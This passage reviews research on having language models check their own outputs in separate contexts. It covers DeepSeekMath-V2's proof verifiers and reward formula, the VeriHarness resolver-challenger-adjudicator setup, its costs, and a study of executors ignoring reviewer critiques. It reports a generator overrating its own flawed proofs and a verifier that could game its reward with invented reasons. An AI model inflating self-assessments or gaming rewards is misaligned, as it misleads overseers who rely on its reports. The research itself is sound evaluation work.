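Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe the calls in their proof-writing system in more detail:

| Call | What it receives |
|---|---|
| Generator | The problem and the scoring rules |
| Verifier | The problem, the written proof and the scoring rules |
| Meta-verifier | The same, plus the verifier's analysis |
| Generator, revising | An earlier proof and an analysis of its faults |

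The verifier doesn't receive the generator's thinking. It lists any faults and gives the proof a score of 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw.

Shao and colleagues noticed that when the generator wrote a proof and judged it in the same output, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They give no figures for this. Training could explain some or all of the difference, because the verifier's training rewarded it for matching experts' scores, while the generator's had rewarded only the quality of its proofs.

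Their first remedy was more training, with the proof and the generator's judgment still in one output. If *s* is the verifier's score for the proof, *s′* the generator's own score and *m* the meta-verifier's score for the generator's self-analysis, the reward for a correctly formatted output is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m.$$

A generator scores 0 for a fatally flawed proof that it rates as perfect, 0.24 if it instead identifies the flaw and explains it well, and 1 for a perfect proof with an accurate self-analysis.

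After this training, the generator's own scores helped identify its better proofs. Shao and colleagues had the generator attempt each problem in a set of olympiad problems 32 times, then picked the proof it scored highest. The final verifier graded these proofs well above the average attempt. A model can therefore learn to judge a proof in the context that produced it, although the grader here came from the same training process as the generator. This fits Kamoi and colleagues' earlier conclusion that self-correction can work after a lot of training.

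The meta-verifier judges whether the verifier's reasons are sound. Without this check, a verifier could earn its full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score for an invented reason, and a generator revising the proof would then try to fix a fault that doesn't exist. Using the meta-verifier's judgments to reward the verifier raised the average quality of its analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without changing the accuracy of its scores. Some improvement was to be expected, because the meta-verifier also measured that quality.

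For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues went back to separate checks, now with one model as both generator and verifier. Each proof had to pass 64 separate analyses. According to human experts, the system fully solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. A single model can therefore do very well when it generates and verifies proofs in separate contexts. Nobody ran the same search with each proof judged in the context that produced it, so we don't know how much worse the results would have been.

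### VeriHarness: three contexts for ten attempts

In long office tasks, an agent works through a folder of files and produces a report, a spreadsheet or a patch. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *VeriHarness*, have a model attempt each task ten times and then use the same model to check the attempts in three contexts:

1. The resolver looks for claims on which the attempts disagree, and tests them against the source files.
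2. The challenger looks for errors in claims that all the attempts share, and for requirements that they all missed.
3. The adjudicator receives the task, the attempts and both sets of findings, but not the other two conversations. It picks an attempt to build on, lists the changes to make, and then makes them.

In one example, the task asks for a company's revenue. Two attempts take 100 million from a draft report, a third takes 120 million from the final report, and all three label the figure as US dollars. The resolver establishes that the final report replaced the draft. The challenger finds that the currency should be euros, an error that comparing the attempts could not reveal because all three made it.

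Agreement between repeated attempts at a task is weak evidence that they are right. Zhang and colleagues analysed Claude Opus 4.8's attempts at banking, consulting and legal tasks, and found that when all ten attempts agreed on a value, it was wrong 34% of the time. When the attempts disagreed, at least one had the right value 74% of the time, but the most common value was right only 47% of the time.

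These contexts start fresh, but unlike the proof verifiers, they have access to a record of what the generator did in each attempt.

Zhang and colleagues give four reasons why a model might find errors in its own work:

- Exposed alternatives: several attempts put competing answers side by side.
- Focused checking: the verifier can concentrate on testing particular claims.
- Environmental evidence: a targeted lookup or recalculation can turn up something the attempts missed.
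- Accumulated skills: written instructions describe common faults, such as a growth rate that doesn't cover the years in its label.

The list puts separate contexts under focused checking, where they are meant to keep disputed claims from taking attention away from shared ones. It does not include freedom from anchoring.

### What the separate contexts added

These are average scores over five benchmarks:

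| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average single attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| One call reads all ten attempts and picks one | 47.3 | 50.6 |
| One context with access to the files picks one | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| The same, and it also revises the attempt | 50.7 | 53.1 |
| VeriHarness without the written skills | 51.3 | 53.8 |
| VeriHarness with resolver and challenger in one context | 52.6 | 55.3 |
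| Full VeriHarness | 53.4 | 56.1 |

The second row, which is close to an ordinary review in a fresh context, gained 0.1 points with Flash and 1.0 with Opus. Letting the verifier open the files and run code added another 2.1 and 1.0 points, and the written skills added 2.1 and 2.3.

Putting the resolver and the challenger in one context lowered the score by 0.8 points with either model. The score fell on all five benchmarks both times, so the effect is probably real, though small. But this comparison only tests separating the two verifiers from each other, and both were already separate from the generator. No version ran the check in the generator's own conversation. Each of the ten attempts has its own conversation, so it isn't obvious which one a developer would continue.

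A fresh context also didn't stop the challenger from following the attempts too closely. On the banking, consulting and legal tasks, it never rejected a claim that all ten attempts had right. But in about 70% of the shared errors it failed to catch, it had checked a correct intermediate result, and the error was in a later step. Zhang and colleagues say the challenger tends to stop where the attempts stopped. This could be anchoring on the attempts or the same model making the same choice twice. When they later had the model write new skills from its failures, two separate runs produced the same instruction not to treat a recalculation that matches the attempts as confirmation.

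Anthropic's guide to Claude Code recommends reviewing code changes in a fresh context, but it offers this as advice rather than a measured result. Zhang and colleagues tested their much larger procedure, without the final revision, inside several coding tools. With Flash, the scores in Gemini CLI and Codex were within 0.2 points of those from their own program. With Opus, the average score fell from 53.7 in their program to 52.2 in Codex and 51.7 in Claude Code.

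Zhang and colleagues' program opens the separate contexts itself, whereas the coding tools have to carry out the procedure from written instructions. The researchers suspect that this difference explains some of the loss. If they are right, developers who want separate contexts should have their software create them rather than ask an agent to.

### What the extra calls cost

Using VeriHarness to choose one of the ten attempts cost $1.44 per task with Flash and $3.92 with Opus. These prices depend heavily on caching, because providers charge less for text they have already processed. A fresh context can't use the generator's cache, but it soon builds up its own if it works on the same files for many turns. In VeriHarness, 86% to 91% of the input came from the cache. At full price, the same checks would have cost $5.40 with Flash and $13.06 with Opus.

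A pipeline that makes many short calls can lose this advantage. One method that Zhang and colleagues compared with VeriHarness judges attempts in pairs, one criterion at a time, and rereads the whole attempts in each call. With Flash, it cost about ten times as much as VeriHarness and gained half as much. How often calls reread the same material can therefore matter more than the number of contexts.

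Applying the revisions costs about three times as much as choosing an attempt, but the attempts themselves are probably the largest expense. Zhang and colleagues spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 attempts, or nearly $40 for ten.

DeepSeekMath-V2's search uses far more calls. It starts with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, for a total of 4,096 analyses. In each round, it pairs each of the 64 best proofs with eight analyses and writes a revised proof for each pair, producing 512 new proofs. If every new proof also gets 64 analyses, a round takes about 33,000 calls, and the maximum of 16 rounds takes over half a million for one problem.

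If their errors were independent, 64 analyses would almost certainly catch a flaw that each had a 90% chance of missing. Shared blind spots reduce that benefit, as they do for any panel of verifiers.

### When the generator ignores a correct critique

A separate verifier improves the final work only if the system acts on its findings. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied this step in *Precise but Uncoupled*, using 4,181 olympiad-level maths problems and mainly the open model gpt-oss-120b. They compared two ways of organising several calls to the same model, a pipeline and a group discussion. In the pipeline, a planner breaks the problem down, an executor writes an answer, and a reviewer approves it or sends it back. In the group discussion, three peers share one conversation and must all approve an answer before the group submits it.

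| | Pipeline | Group discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful critiques after which the answer changed | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Rate of successful repair guided by the reviewer | 5.1% | 28.6% |

The pipeline reviewer's warnings were correct more often, but the executor usually kept its answer anyway. The group discussion solved more problems. On easy problems, neither arrangement did much better than a single agent that could retry, but on most of the harder ones, working together added about 10 to 20 percentage points.

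The higher precision may only mean that the pipeline's reviewer was more lenient. The approval rule also accounts for some of the group's high rate of change, because a single objection blocks an answer.

Ignored critiques may not explain the whole gap in repairs either. If both rates in the last two rows are shares of the same useful critiques, about 15% of the pipeline's changed answers were successful repairs, compared with 31% in the group discussion. Raising the share of answers the pipeline changed to 93.5% would then raise its repair rate only to about 14%, half the group's.

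Yang and colleagues tried two changes to the pipeline. Requiring the executor to explicitly acknowledge each critique lowered final accuracy. Putting the reviewer's guidance in the executor's working context made it follow the guidance more often, but didn't close the gap. They say these results indicate a direction but don't prove cause. Following every critique wouldn't be ideal anyway, since 14% of the pipeline reviewer's warnings and 36% of the group's were wrong.

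The other systems link finding a fault more closely to fixing it. DeepSeekMath-V2 gives the revising call the proof and an analysis of its faults, while in VeriHarness the adjudicator that decides on changes also makes them. Making these changes raised VeriHarness's score by 1.8 points with Flash and 2.4 with Opus, compared with only choosing an attempt. Neither arrangement requires the verifier to see the generator's conversation, so a developer can withhold that conversation from the verifier and still pass the verifier's findings directly to the call that revises the work.
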